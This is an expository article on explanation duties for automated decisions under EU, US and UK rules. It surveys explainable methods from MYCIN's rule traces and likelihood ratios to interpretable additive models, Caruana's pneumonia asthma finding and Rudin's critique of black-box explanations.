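The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which it defines in two main ways. Annex III lists uses, including scoring people's creditworthiness, triaging emergency patients and helping courts research and interpret the law. Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

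Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to give the deployer clear instructions. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any capability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the Article does not oblige a provider to build in feature attributions or any other particular method.

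Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. A deep network can meet both Articles if its provider tests it thoroughly and documents where it fails. Neither Article explicitly requires an explanation to be faithful to the system. But a doctor who is given a false reason for an output can hardly interpret that output correctly, so a provider that supplies explanations should be ready to show that they are faithful.

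Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer makes using the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover critical infrastructure systems, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

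Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so an applicant refused by a loan officer who looked at a score can use it. Most patients can't, because a system that is high-risk only as part of a medical device falls under Annex I, which Article 86 doesn't cover. Emergency triage is an exception, so a hospital that used the pneumonia score to sort arriving patients might have to explain its decisions under Article 86.

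The deployer of a deep network can easily describe the network's role, for example that the score counted against the applicant and that an officer then checked income and debts. The "main elements of the decision" are less clear. If the officer simply followed the score, the main elements lie inside the network, and a letter that gives only "the score was too low" as the reason seems unlikely to be meaningful. If the officer had independent reasons, the deployer can give those. So the explanation a deployer owes may depend partly on how much of the assessment its own staff did.

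Most of these duties are not yet in force because an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The main obligations for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Articles 13 and 14, in Chapter III of the Act, follow those dates, so a credit-scoring system has to comply about eight months before a system in a medical device. The Commission can also limit how far the Act applies to products covered by other laws with equivalent AI rules.

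The right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and White & Case note that the postponement covers only Chapter III. A deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk under Article 86 until December 2027, because Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in Chapter III. The first reading looks better, but a lender can avoid the dispute by answering requests now, especially since many refused applicants can also rely on the GDPR.

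### Refusing credit in the United States

For decades, US lenders have had to give applicants reasons for refusing them credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. It may not just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. Business borrowers have similar rights, though the rules are looser for larger firms.

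The official commentary on Regulation B comes close to defining faithfulness. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it would look odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender has to say so in the notice. However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. An American applicant can therefore learn that "debts relative to income" counted against them without learning what level of debt would have been acceptable, which the EU Court's counterfactual would show.

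Even with a simple score, picking the principal reasons takes some judgement. Under the commentary, the lender may, among other methods, compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The refused applicant from earlier had 6 points for missed payments and 2 for high debts. Suppose that four in five of the people who only just passed had two missed payments and low debts, and the rest had one missed payment and high debts. They average 5.4 points for missed payments and 0.4 for debts. The applicant is worse by 0.6 on missed payments and by 1.6 on debts, so debts come first. But if all applicants average 2 points for missed payments and 1 for debts, the second method gives gaps of 4 and 1, so missed payments come first.

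With only two factors, the notice would list both and their order would hardly matter. With a deep network that has 200 inputs, the choice of comparison can determine which four reasons appear. The network also doesn't assign a fixed number of points to each input, so the lender must estimate the contributions with a feature attribution. The law permits this, but the lender remains responsible for the accuracy of the reasons.

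In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Lenders that use post-hoc methods must be able to validate them as approximations of the model, and the Bureau warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models. In 2023 it added that lenders can't pick the nearest reason from a sample form if that reason is not the true one.

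The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which these circulars interpret. The Bureau can withdraw such documents, as it did with 67 pieces of guidance in May 2025, but the duty would remain. The changes to Regulation B that the Bureau proposed in November 2025 chiefly concern discrimination and would not change the notice of refusal. A lender in 2026 should therefore treat the duty as binding, even if it expects little federal enforcement. Crosman reports that Colorado will add its own requirements on data and corrections on 1 January.

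A lender that uses a deep network can meet the US duty only if it can show that the stated reasons match the model. Regulation B is stricter on this point than the FDA's guidance, although a wrong medical recommendation can do far more harm. The difference makes sense because a doctor can examine the patient and overrule the software, while a refused applicant has little to go on except the lender's letter.

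### Lawyers' duty to verify AI work

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies existing rules of professional conduct to lawyers' use of generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, but don't have to become experts in it. They must also verify or review its output to a degree that fits the tool and the task.

The Opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer need not read every contract if they have already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of documents and found them accurate. This is validation in the sense used here, and it suits summaries of routine contracts better than court filings. A single invented citation in a filing can bring a sanction, so lawyers have to check each authority they cite.

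Lawyers owe these duties to their clients and to the court. They must tell a client about the AI when the client asks, or when its output, such as an estimate of the likely outcome of a trial, will influence a significant decision in the case. The Opinion is advisory, and the binding rules come from the states and the courts. In federal civil cases, Rule 11 already requires a lawyer who signs a filing to have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual basis. In June 2025, the High Court in England held similarly in *Ayinde* that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them.

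A lawyer can check a legal proposition without an explanation of the language model, because the evidence for it exists outside the tool. A doctor often has no comparable record against which to check a prediction about one patient. This is why the rules for lawyers focus on the answer, while those for medical software and credit give more attention to the basis for it.

### What the UK has recommended for healthcare

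The UK is still designing its rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up an independent National Commission in September 2025 to advise on healthcare AI. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Respondents wanted to know when and how AI is used in their care (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026).

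The Commission recommended that healthcare organisations across the UK adopt "a proportionate, system-level approach" to telling people about AI in patient care (quoted in Robinson, 2026, *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*). Under this approach, a hospital could say more about a tool that reads scans than about one that books appointments. The Commission also recommended that the public be able to search for safety information on a particular AI device, including adverse incidents, and that the MHRA introduce ways to identify devices and their versions after release. A doctor investigating a device's bad recommendation would need to know which version made it, since versions may behave differently.

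Other recommendations concern the professionals. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* lists user-centred design and transparency for device users among them. It also describes a proposal that contracts between makers and healthcare providers state who handles which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". According to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), a statement from HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, the MHRA should also give makers guidance on human factors (how people actually work with a device) in development, design and testing. That guidance would be a good place to require tests of whether clinicians can use an explanation.

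The government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026), but they do not yet bind hospitals or makers. For patients, the Commission mostly proposes notice and safety information, which an organisation can supply as easily for a deep network as for any other system. Patients would not learn from it why the software gave a particular result. That emphasis fits the Commission's evidence. In workshops with 78 members of the public, accuracy was the top priority, and participants regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI.

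### The duties side by side

The last row of this table describes recommendations, and the Article 13 and 14 duties apply from the later dates given above.

| Duty | Recipient, and who owes it | Content | Is faithfulness required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth US criterion for decision-support software outside device regulation | Clinician, from the maker | Enough information to review the basis of a recommendation independently | Implied, but the FDA sets no test |
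| GDPR right to information on automated decisions | Affected person, from the controller | Which personal data the controller used and how, in plain terms | Yes: the principles "actually applied" |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer, from the provider | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy, risks and how to interpret the output | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system, from the provider | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it | Not expressly, though a false explanation would defeat the purpose |
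| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person, from the deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly, but the account must be "clear and meaningful" |
| US notice of credit refusal | Applicant, from the lender | The specific principal reasons | Yes: the factors actually considered or scored |
| Lawyers' professional duties | Client and court, from the lawyer | Verified work, and disclosure to the client in some cases | No: the output itself must be right |
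| UK National Commission's recommendations | Patients and device users, from healthcare organisations, makers and the MHRA | Notice that AI is in use, safety information and clearer information for users | Not for notice or safety information |

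## Getting explanations from systems built on an explicit model

A model-based system can often give the reasons that US credit law and the GDPR demand by printing part of its own computation or by rerunning it with one thing changed. The method depends on whether the model consists of rules, probabilities, the parts of a device or a set of possible actions.

### Rules: how MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

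MYCIN identified the bacteria causing an infection and recommended drugs, using rules its builders had acquired from medical experts. Each rule had conditions, a conclusion and a certainty factor, a number expressing how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. In one rule, the conditions were that an organism was round and Gram-negative on a standard staining test, the conclusion was that it was *Neisseria*, and the certainty factor was 0.8.

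MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it took each rule that could settle the identity and checked the rule's conditions. If a condition was unknown, establishing it became a new goal, which MYCIN pursued through other rules or by asking the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the record MYCIN kept as it went, a tree of goals that listed the rules tried for each goal, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why.

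MYCIN took its explanations from this tree. In one consultation, it displayed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program went one step up the tree and printed the rule it was applying. The organism was already known to be Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection had not come from the hospital, the program would conclude with certainty 0.8 that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY brought up the rule that used the family to identify the exact organism. Typing HOW moved down the tree. When the doctor used it to check the finding that the organism could live with or without oxygen, the program printed a reference to Rule 27. For the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

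MYCIN's builders assembled every rule from 60 basic elements that the program could translate into English. The program could therefore print whichever rule it was using, and nobody had to write a separate explanation that might stop matching the rule.

The tree also showed why the program had *not* done something. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a meningitis case in which the doctor asked afterwards whether MYCIN had considered steroids, which weaken the immune system. MYCIN had not asked about steroids because the doctor had already answered "no" when asked whether the patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences). From that answer, MYCIN used one rule to conclude with certainty that the patient was not immunosuppressed, and another to conclude that the patient had not received steroids. The rule linking steroids to unusual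 bacteria therefore failed at its fourth condition. A doctor who had forgotten a steroid prescription when answering could see where the mistake came in.

### Probabilities: reading the weight of each finding

Suppose 10% of patients like the one in the clinic have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. The doctor makes two findings. The first occurs in 60% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, so its likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6. The second occurs in 40% of people with the disease and 80% of people without it, so its ratio is 0.5. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, combines the findings by multiplying the starting odds by each ratio in turn.

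1/9 × 6 × 0.5 = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%. To see what each finding did, the system can leave it out and calculate again:

| Findings used | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| First only | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Second only | 1 to 18 | 5% |
| Both | 1 to 3 | 25% |

The doctor can tell the patient that the first finding made the disease more likely and the second made it less likely, and that without the second the probability would have been 40%.

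Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The first finding then adds about 2.6 doublings of the odds, and the second subtracts one. According to *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce noted this property in 1878 and called the logarithm the "weight of evidence". Unlike changes in percentage points, these weights don't depend on the order in which the doctor counts the findings. The first finding adds 30 points if counted first (from 10% to 40%) but only about 20 if counted second (from 5% to 25%). If a screen showed "this finding added 30 points", that figure would depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

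The same ratios can show why a test is worth doing. The diagnostic system in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* draws a bar for each possible test result, showing how strongly that result would favour one of the two leading diagnoses over the other. In one example, finding a certain type of cell would favour early AIDS over a benign condition by a factor of more than 100, while its absence would favour the benign condition by a factor of almost 10. The system also shows the cost of the test.

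Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that having the first finding doesn't change the chance of having the second, either among people with the disease or among people without it. Suppose that only 40% of healthy people with the first finding have the second, instead of 80%. Among patients with the first finding, the second is then equally common with and without the disease, so its ratio is 1 and the right answer is 40%. A program that assumed independence would still report 25%, with two clear weights that add up correctly.

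Overlapping findings cause the opposite problem. *Induction and Uncertainty Management Techniques Applied to Veterinary Medical Diagnosis* warns that a program can count the same evidence several times if it appears in different forms. If a record contained the first finding twice under different names, the program would multiply by 6 twice and report 80% when the evidence supports only 40%. Medical tests can also miss the same cases. When two tests for an infection are positively dependent, the second is worse at detecting infected people whom the first missed, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, so a second negative result is less reassuring than it would be from an independent test.

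The usual remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect the variables that directly depend on each other and a table gives the probabilities for each variable. The network can represent the link between the two findings and get 40%. But the weight of the second finding then depends on what else the doctor has observed, which makes the explanation harder to write. According to *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (2020), a paper on clinical decision support, most methods measure each finding's impact on the result and drop the findings whose impact falls below a threshold. They then separate supporting from conflicting findings and trace how the evidence reaches the conclusion through the variables in between. A poorly chosen threshold can mislead. For example, ten findings that each raise the odds by 10% together multiply them by 2.6, but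 a summary might leave out all ten.

### Devices: working out which part is broken

MYCIN's rules record the experience of experts. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, contrasts this with diagnosis that uses only a description of how a system is built and an observation that conflicts with it. A standard example comes from de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*. A circuit has three multipliers, M1 to M3, and two adders, A1 and A2:

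- M1 computes X = A × C
- M2 computes Y = B × D
- M3 computes Z = C × E
- A1 computes F = X + Y
- A2 computes G = Y + Z

The inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3. If every part works, X, Y and Z are all 6, and the outputs F and G are both 12. An engineer measures G = 12 but F = 10.

The program looks for conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, F would be 12, but it is 10, so at least one of them is broken. The second conflict is less obvious because it involves G, the output that looks right. If M1 and A1 worked, X would be 6, so Y would have to be 4 to make F = 10. If M3 and A2 also worked, G would be 4 + 6 = 10, but it is 12, so at least one of M1, A1, M3 and A2 is broken.

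A diagnosis must include at least one part from every conflict, and it is minimal if no part can be dropped. Reiter proved that this method finds exactly the right diagnoses in general. This example has four minimal diagnoses: A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 and A2 together, and M2 and M3 together. M2 can't be the only broken part, because the wrong value of Y that made F = 10 would also have made G = 10.

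The program can then recommend what to measure next. If each part has an independent 1% chance of failing, any particular single fault is 99 times as likely in advance as any particular double fault, so the broken part is most likely A1 or M1. Measuring X distinguishes the two, because a value of 4 means M1 is broken, while a value of 6 means M1 is working and A1 is probably at fault. An engineer can check each step with simple arithmetic. The program needs only a description of how the parts behave when they work, not a list of the ways they fail.

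Reiter meant the theory to cover medicine too, and showed how to write "an adult's heart normally beats 70 to 90 times a minute" as a statement about a working part. But doctors have nothing like a complete circuit diagram of a patient, so they can rarely rule out other explanations so neatly.

### Plans: "why not the other action?"

A planner is a program that receives a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, each with its conditions and effects. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. People who receive a plan mostly want to know why it does one thing rather than another. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 participants three plans and collected 168 questions, about 90% of which were of this kind.

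Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, answer questions about why a planner chose one action over another by imposing the user's alternative and solving the problem again. In their example, two robotic rovers have to collect samples, take a picture and send back the data. The planner's solution takes 53 units of time and has Rover 0 collect a rock sample. A user asks why Rover 1 didn't collect it. Fox and colleagues deleted Rover 0's version of that action from the model and ran the planner again. The new plan took 63 units, so the user's alternative would add 10 units of time.

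This shows that the alternative is worse but, as Fox and colleagues admit, hardly shows why. In the new plan, Rover 1 did everything. When they required the plan to use Rover 0 at least once, the planner merely added a pointless drive. When they required Rover 0 to achieve one of the goals without taking the rock sample, the planner found no plan at all. The reason was in the problem description. Rover 0 could not reach the soil site, and only Rover 1 had a suitable camera for the picture. Re-running the planner narrowed the search for this reason, but a person still had to find it.

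Krarup and colleagues turned the common types of question into constraints that a program can add to the model automatically. The user can add one constraint after another until satisfied. Sometimes the user's suggestion leads to a better plan than the original, since planners don't always find the best one. The method can explain what the model allows but not how the planner searched.

A failed re-run also needs careful wording. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) studies problems in which some quantities change continuously, such as the water level in a tank. No general procedure can always tell whether such a problem has a solution, so a planner may fail even though a plan exists. Sarwar adds a separate check that can sometimes prove, within set limits, that no plan exists. If a hospital scheduler finds no way to bring a patient's operation forward, the doctor should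 know, before telling the patient, whether an earlier date is impossible or the program just didn't find one.

### Why an explicit model is easier to explain

In each of these systems, people defined the parts of the model before it ran. For example, M2 is a multiplier, and 10% is the share of patients with the disease. The explanation can therefore use the model's own terms, and an expert can object to any of them. With a deep network, a researcher first has to discover what the weights represent, if they represent anything that has a name.

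An explanation taken directly from an explicit model's calculation gives the reasons the system used. For example, a lender whose system adds up points or multiplies likelihood ratios can print the factors it scored, without a separate study of whether they match what the system did. But a lender that shortens the list, or has a language model rewrite it in a friendlier tone, must check the finished letter against the calculation.

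Users can ask "what if" of either kind of system by changing an input and running it again, as when a lender reruns a deep network with a smaller debt. An explicit model also lets the user change an assumption. Suppose the model assumes that 10% of healthy people have the first finding, but a doctor knows that the figure is 20% for healthy people of the patient's age. Correcting it lowers the finding's likelihood ratio from 6 to 3 and the probability of disease from 25% to 14%. The doctor could not make this correction directly in a deep network, because no single weight represents how common a finding is in healthy people.

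The same edit repairs the model for later patients without changing the ratios for the other findings. Developers can correct a deep network by training it further, but that may change its answers in unrelated cases. Explicit models can also be hard to repair. Preece says the hardest faults in MYCIN came from unexpected interactions among rules, each of which could look sensible.

### What the model leaves out

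When Clancey tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, he found that its traces were less informative than they seemed. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight but did not include the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor treating a dangerous infection might accept stained teeth if no other drug would work, but MYCIN's explanation left out the side effect that the doctor would need to weigh against the infection.

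The certainty factors were also hard to interpret. In rules about causes, they generally combined how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment, so a doctor who read "0.8" couldn't tell how much of it reflected probability. Even the order of MYCIN's questions could lack a medical reason. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered Rule 535 before Rule 543.

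Adding the missing reasons takes work, and the experts may not have them ready. Clancey reports that physicians very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct. He wrote a program that linked 40 rules about bacterial meningitis to the steps by which an infection develops. For alcoholism, it explained that the patient may inhale bacteria from the mouth and throat into the lungs and has weakened defences. The reader still had to know how bacteria get from the lungs to the lining of the brain. Rewriting the rules around such steps would not have suited diagnosis, because doctors can't observe many of the steps directly. Preece describes a successor, NEOMYCIN, that separately stored causal rules, a classification of diseases and the strategy for asking questions.

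Explicit models become harder for people to read as they grow. MYCIN's chains of rules were mostly short, and longer ones are harder to follow. In a Bayesian network, a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows unless the builders assume a simpler way of combining the causes. The five-part circuit has 32 possible combinations of working and broken parts, and a circuit with 50 parts has more than a quadrillion. De Kleer and Williams made the problem more manageable by storing only minimal conflicts and diagnoses, which also gives the engineer a much shorter list to read.

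A model can also be clear and wrong. The description of the circuit allows for faults in any of the five parts but assumes that the connections are good. If the real fault were a bad connection between M1 and A1, the program would still diagnose broken parts and give a valid argument for the diagnosis. The builders could add connections to the list of possible faults, but only if they thought of it. Explicit models therefore need validation as much as deep networks do. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, warns that people may give a wrong result more authority when it comes with a structured, auditable trace. User tests are needed to find out whether readers notice a false premise. Clancey once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but years later he thought it would have been more accurate to call them "our representations" of what three doctors knew.

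The need for expert labour is another obstacle. Leonelli describes getting a network's structure from experts as costly and slow, and experts may disagree. A program can instead learn the structure from data, just as it can learn many small interpretable models. But a model learned from past decisions on welfare benefits will reproduce those decisions, including any that misapplied the law.

All these systems also start from facts that already have names. The doctor using MYCIN typed in the result of the Gram stain, and the engineer measured F. A chest X-ray is a grid of perhaps a million brightness values, and nobody has written rules that lead reliably from those values to pneumonia. Free text poses a similar problem, because there are countless ways to write in a file that somebody has lost their job.

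### Letting a network read and a model reason

In a hybrid system, a learned network turns a scan or document into named facts, and an explicit model reasons from them. Leonelli proposes such a design for text, called the Glassbox Framework. A language model reads the document and suggests values for variables that experts have defined in advance. A Bayesian network checks whether the values are consistent, sends doubtful ones back for a second reading, and calculates the result. Another language model puts the result into words.

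Leonelli illustrates the design with an application for welfare benefits. The language model classifies the applicant as unemployed with high confidence, but also detects weak signs of regular income. Unemployment and regular income rarely occur together, so the Bayesian network triggers a second check of the income evidence. That check finds none, and the network puts the probability of eligibility at 87%. The applicant could then challenge a particular item, such as the record of contributions. The case and its numbers are hypothetical, and Leonelli presents the framework as a research programme with several unsolved problems.

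One of those problems is how much to trust the network that reads the data. Leonelli argues that the explicit model should treat what the language model extracts as uncertain evidence, by giving it a likelihood ratio. In the disease example, suppose an image network looks for the first finding, which is present in 60% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. The network reports the finding in 90% of scans that contain it and, wrongly, in 20% of scans that don't. It will then report the finding for 62% of people with the disease and 27% of people without it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.3 for a report, compared with 6 for the finding itself, so a report raises the probability of disease from 10% to 20%. A system that treated the report as certain would raise it to 40%.

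This calculation requires measured error rates, and it assumes that the network makes mistakes equally often in sick and healthy people. A hospital can measure the rates and test the assumption on scans that radiologists have already labelled. A language model's own confidence is a poor substitute for measured error rates because, as Leonelli notes, nobody has worked out how to turn it into a proper likelihood ratio.

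The hybrid explains every step after the language model reads the file, but not why the model took a passage to mean "unemployed". Leonelli, comparing the framework with post-hoc methods, describes it as faithful by its structure, which is true only of the Bayesian network. The consistency check catches values that clash, but it will miss a misread number of contributions that fits the rest of the file. Leonelli also warns that a language model may systematically miss the wording that matters, and that the structure of the Bayesian network would not reveal this. The language model that writes up the result can also introduce errors.

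A professional who can check the facts a system names doesn't need to know how the network found them. A caseworker can look up the contribution record if the system cites the page, and a radiologist can look for the nodule that the network reports. But if the network reports something no person can see in the scan, such as a texture associated with early disease, the doctor has to take that input on trust, even if the reasoning that follows from it is clear.

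## Choosing between an interpretable model and a deep network

Building a model by hand takes expert labour that many organisations can't spare, but most hospitals and lenders have records of thousands of past cases. From these records, a program can learn either a small model that people can read or a deep network that they can't. The readable model isn't necessarily less accurate, although many people assume it must be. Any difference in accuracy depends on the data, and an organisation can measure it by training both.

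### Points scores, rule lists and additive models

Like the lender's rule described earlier, the model in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is a points score. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Two or more previous arrests add a point, as does being aged 18 to 24, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 0 means a 27% risk, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73%. If none of the other items applies, a 22-year-old with two previous arrests scores 2 and a 45-year-old with the same record scores 0. A program called RiskSLIM chose both the items and the points from data.

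A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, and the first one that fits the case decides it. A program called CORELS produced this one from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
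- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS keeps the list short by searching for the one with the lowest value of

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

CORELS applies a penalty, λ, to each rule. If λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the past cases. RiskSLIM applies a similar penalty to each item in a score.

An additive model is more flexible. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

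g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂).

For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, E[y] is its probability, and g converts that to the logarithm of the odds. The constant b sets the average risk. Each curve f shows how much one input raises or lowers the risk, and a pairwise term covers two inputs whose effects depend on each other. A points score is a crude additive model in which every curve is a set of steps.

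The best-known example is *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which predicted deaths from pneumonia. Average risk in the data was about 10%, which makes b about −2.2. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If all the other terms are zero, an 86-year-old with that fever totals −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which is a 30% risk. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, the total is −1.47 and the risk is 19%. One of the pairwise terms combines age and cancer, because cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients.

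### The asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues used pneumonia data from a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could identify low-risk patients for treatment at home. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, and has 46 inputs for each patient, such as age, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients of a large hospital would be readmitted within 30 days, using 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing.

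They measured accuracy by AUC. For pneumonia, this is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk of death for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
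| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (many decision trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs came first on pneumonia, but the gap between the best and worst models is smaller than the margin of error. With roughly 470 deaths among the test patients, a standard formula gives each pneumonia figure a 95% margin of about ±0.02. The table is good evidence that the additive models were about as accurate as the others.

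It contains no neural network. The networks of the 1990s had outscored logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them about level with the additive model. On another pneumonia dataset, they had scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, and Caruana and colleagues did not try to match that much larger lead with an additive model.

The 1990s team nevertheless decided against using the networks on patients. A separate rule-learning program in the project had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the team wanted to decide who could stay at home, where asthmatic patients would not get intensive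 care. A model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk could lead doctors to send home the patients who most needed a hospital.

The usual test on held-out patients could not reveal this error, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care and their outcomes matched the low predicted risk. Removing the asthma effect could even make a model look less accurate. Caruana (2022) points out in a later talk that a health insurer can use the unrepaired model to predict deaths under the usual care, but that the model needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

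In the additive model, the asthma term was visibly below zero. Caruana and colleagues could remove it or change it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. They set each term to average zero across the training patients, so removing one does not shift the average prediction. Choosing a new value for the asthma term requires medical judgement, because the records show how asthmatic patients fared with intensive care, not how they would have fared at home.

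A neural network has no such curve, because it spreads the effect of asthma over many units. The 1990s team could have tested for the asthma effect by switching that input on and off, and they knew ways to retrain the network without it. They were more worried about patterns that nobody had thought to test for. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned to associate pregnancy with low risk.

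That worry was reasonable. The additive model showed that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, probably because those patients got care sooner. The rule-learning program had missed both patterns. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, reports that the researchers believe the old network had also learned the chest-pain pattern without anyone knowing. The strange shape of the heart-rate curve exposed a fault in the records. Nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120 because the hospitals had entered zero for every rate they considered normal.

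Additive models can also grow too large to read. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could look through in an afternoon, but the readmission model has more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues therefore listed the terms that mattered most for one patient, such as 19 hospital stays in the past year. The list explains the prediction accurately, but nobody is likely to find a bad curve by reading all 4,000 terms. Koike (2026) objects in *BAM* that even single terms are often too jagged for a practitioner to check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts every pairwise term to a simple smooth shape, and it came close to the accuracy of the standard models on six datasets.

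### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for people to follow. Rudin argues that nobody should use one for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model would do as well, and that adding an explanation does not solve the problem. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. If the explanation matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. This argument is strong against simplified copies of a whole model but weaker against a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can confirm by running the model again.

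Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the formula secret. The four-line rule list above has similar error rates on the Broward County data, using only age, sex and previous offences. Because the formula is secret, judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so they can't tell how far to adjust for it. Its length also makes data errors likely. With 130 entries per defendant, a 1% typing error rate would put at least one error in about 73% of files.

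COMPAS has also shown how an approximate explanation can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal record, so a model that never uses race could produce the same result. Because the formula is secret, outsiders can't read it to check whether it uses race.

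COMPAS is less useful as evidence about deep networks. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would probably count as interpretable if its maker published it. The comparison shows that a long, secret questionnaire was no better than a four-line model, but that doesn't mean a four-line model would match a good deep network.

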